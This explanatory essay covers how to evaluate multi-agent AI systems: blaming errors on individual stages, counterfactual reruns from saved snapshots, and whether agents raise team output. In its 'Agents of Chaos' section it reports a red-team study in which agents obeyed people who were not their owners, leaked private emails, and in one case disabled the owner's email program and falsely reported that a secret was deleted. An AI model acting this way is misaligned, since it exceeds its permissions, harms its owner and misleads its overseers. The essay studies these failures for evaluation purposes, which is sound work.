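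Barrak also measured how often each model repaired a wrong answer from the previous stage or spoiled a right one. Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 10.0% and spoiled 0.25% as an executor, but repaired 3.0% and spoiled 1.9% as a critic. Gemini repaired only 1.3% as an executor, and Barrak calls it a weak corrector. But these rates appear to be shares of all AGIEval cases, not of the wrong answers a model received. Gemini was never the executor after GPT-4o, the weakest planner, so it had far fewer errors to repair.

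Barrak attributes gains of up to 36 points over a simple pipeline to structured handoffs, in which each agent passes on its answer in a fixed format. The largest gain, from 61.4% to 97.6% on programming questions with three Claude Sonnet 4 agents, probably has another cause. About 96% of Claude's first answers as planner were already right before any handoff, although the same model scored only 53.5% alone. Different prompts or a clearer answer format could explain most of that improvement.

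Barrak's rule also attributes each wrong final answer to exactly one stage. If all three stages are wrong, the rule attributes the failure to the planner, even though the executor or the critic could have corrected the planner's error. Developers may want to know whether a better critic would have prevented the failure. In most real work, they also have no answer key.

### Running the task again with one change

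Suppose Saturday's move leaves out the table of customer addresses. The planning agent used an outdated list of tables, and the checking agent compared the copied tables with the same list. Developers can restore the system from a snapshot saved before the planning step, correct the list and run the task again. In a separate rerun, they can leave the list unchanged and tell the checking agent to compare the copied tables with the old database.

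If either change alone prevents the loss, both agents contributed to the failure, but only the planning agent's mistake meets the definition of a decisive error. Improving the check may be the better repair, because it would also catch other mistakes. In a different failure, preventing the loss might require both changes, and then no single step would count as the decisive error.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp want every claim that something in an agent's history caused its behaviour to be supported by reruns of this kind, or by a method that such reruns have validated. In a rerun, developers can correct an earlier error, insert a new one, replace part of the history with neutral text of the same length, or attribute the same words to a different source. In one experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, models explicitly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed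 to come from a user or a tool than when it appeared among their own thoughts. A separate reviewer might therefore catch an error that an agent misses in its own notes, even if both use the same model.

One rerun is weak evidence of whether a change fixed a failure, because an agent's behaviour depends partly on chance. If the unchanged task fails 60% of the time, 40% of reruns will succeed without any repair. Developers therefore need several reruns with the change and several without it.

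The saved copy also has to be complete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools fail at random. With a tool failure rate of 20%, the restored run differed from the original in 20 of the 24 states, although the saved data matched exactly. The saved copy didn't include the current position of the random number generator, and once they restored that too, all 24 runs matched. The final score never changed, so a check of results alone would have missed the problem. Their test used a fixed sequence of actions without a language model, so it doesn't show how much such differences would affect an agent. In real deployments, developers also can't take back an email that has reached Erik, so they need simulated versions of outside services for their reruns.

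### What happened when many people could reach an agent

Controlled tests can show the effect of a change, but only for the tasks and people their designers thought to include. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) looked for unexpected problems in a live setting. Twenty AI researchers were invited to interact with six agents for two weeks and try to make them fail. Each agent had an owner, its own virtual machine, an email account, persistent memory and broad permission to run commands. Other people could also write to it by email or in a shared chat. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

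Shapira and colleagues describe 11 cases of failure. Agents carried out most of the requests they received from people who weren't their owners, and some disclosed private emails. One agent agreed to keep a secret for someone else and later disabled its owner's email program to get rid of the email containing it. The agent reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox. In another case, two agents replied to each other for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

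Shapira and colleagues attribute many of these failures to the agents' lack of a stakeholder model, a consistent picture of whom they serve, whom they deal with and what they owe each of them. The agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, most recently or most insistently.

In five other cases, the agents resisted. Two agents rejected a message whose sender claimed to be their real owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. They were right, but both had checked the claim through one of the supposedly compromised accounts, so their agreement added no independent evidence.

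The email case also shows why an investigator should check the mailbox or database directly instead of relying on the agent's report. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without any error signal. People can misread events too. One owner saw two agents apparently stuck in an endless exchange, panicked and shut one of them down, but a user had been keeping them going by stepping in every few messages.

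Finding the cause doesn't settle who is responsible. For the disabled email program, Shapira and colleagues consider whether responsibility lies with the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who set no limits, the developers of the agent software or the company that trained the model, but they leave the question open. Reruns could show which change would have prevented the damage, but a company also has to decide in advance who sets an agent's limits and who is responsible for them.

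Case reports like these show that a failure can happen but don't measure how often it does. The researchers were trying to cause failures and could continue until one occurred, and the software was at an early stage. A company can still use the cases as a list of situations to test.

### Whether the team gets more done

An agent can pass all these tests and still do little for the company. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. The gap is large, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the first is a maximum.

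One possible reason is that writing code is only part of the work. Suppose coding makes up 36% of the effort behind a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The total effort falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77% of the original, so the same people can release about 30% more.

In a team, the rest of the work often falls to somebody else. The title of a 2026 paper by He and colleagues, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, describes a problem this can cause. If five programmers each submit four changes a week and Carla can review 20, she keeps up. If each submits 11 with an agent's help, the backlog grows by 35 changes a week, and the team releases no more than before. A company that counts only submitted changes would still consider the agent a success.

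The benefits of AI and of teamwork can also overlap. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to work alone or in pairs, with or without a language model. People who worked alone with the model developed product ideas about as good as those from pairs without it. Pairs with the model did only slightly better on average than individuals with it. The experiment measured the quality of ideas from a short workshop, so it doesn't show how teams would do over several months.

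Field data can show whether more work gets finished, but often not why, because teams that choose to use an agent may differ from those that don't. A company can get better evidence by giving the agent to randomly chosen teams first. It should choose whole teams rather than individuals, because if only half the people in a channel use the agent, the others may have to review its output. Comparing the two groups would then make the agent look better because it had slowed down the people who don't use it. The company should also measure something the whole team finishes, such as releases that still work a month later.
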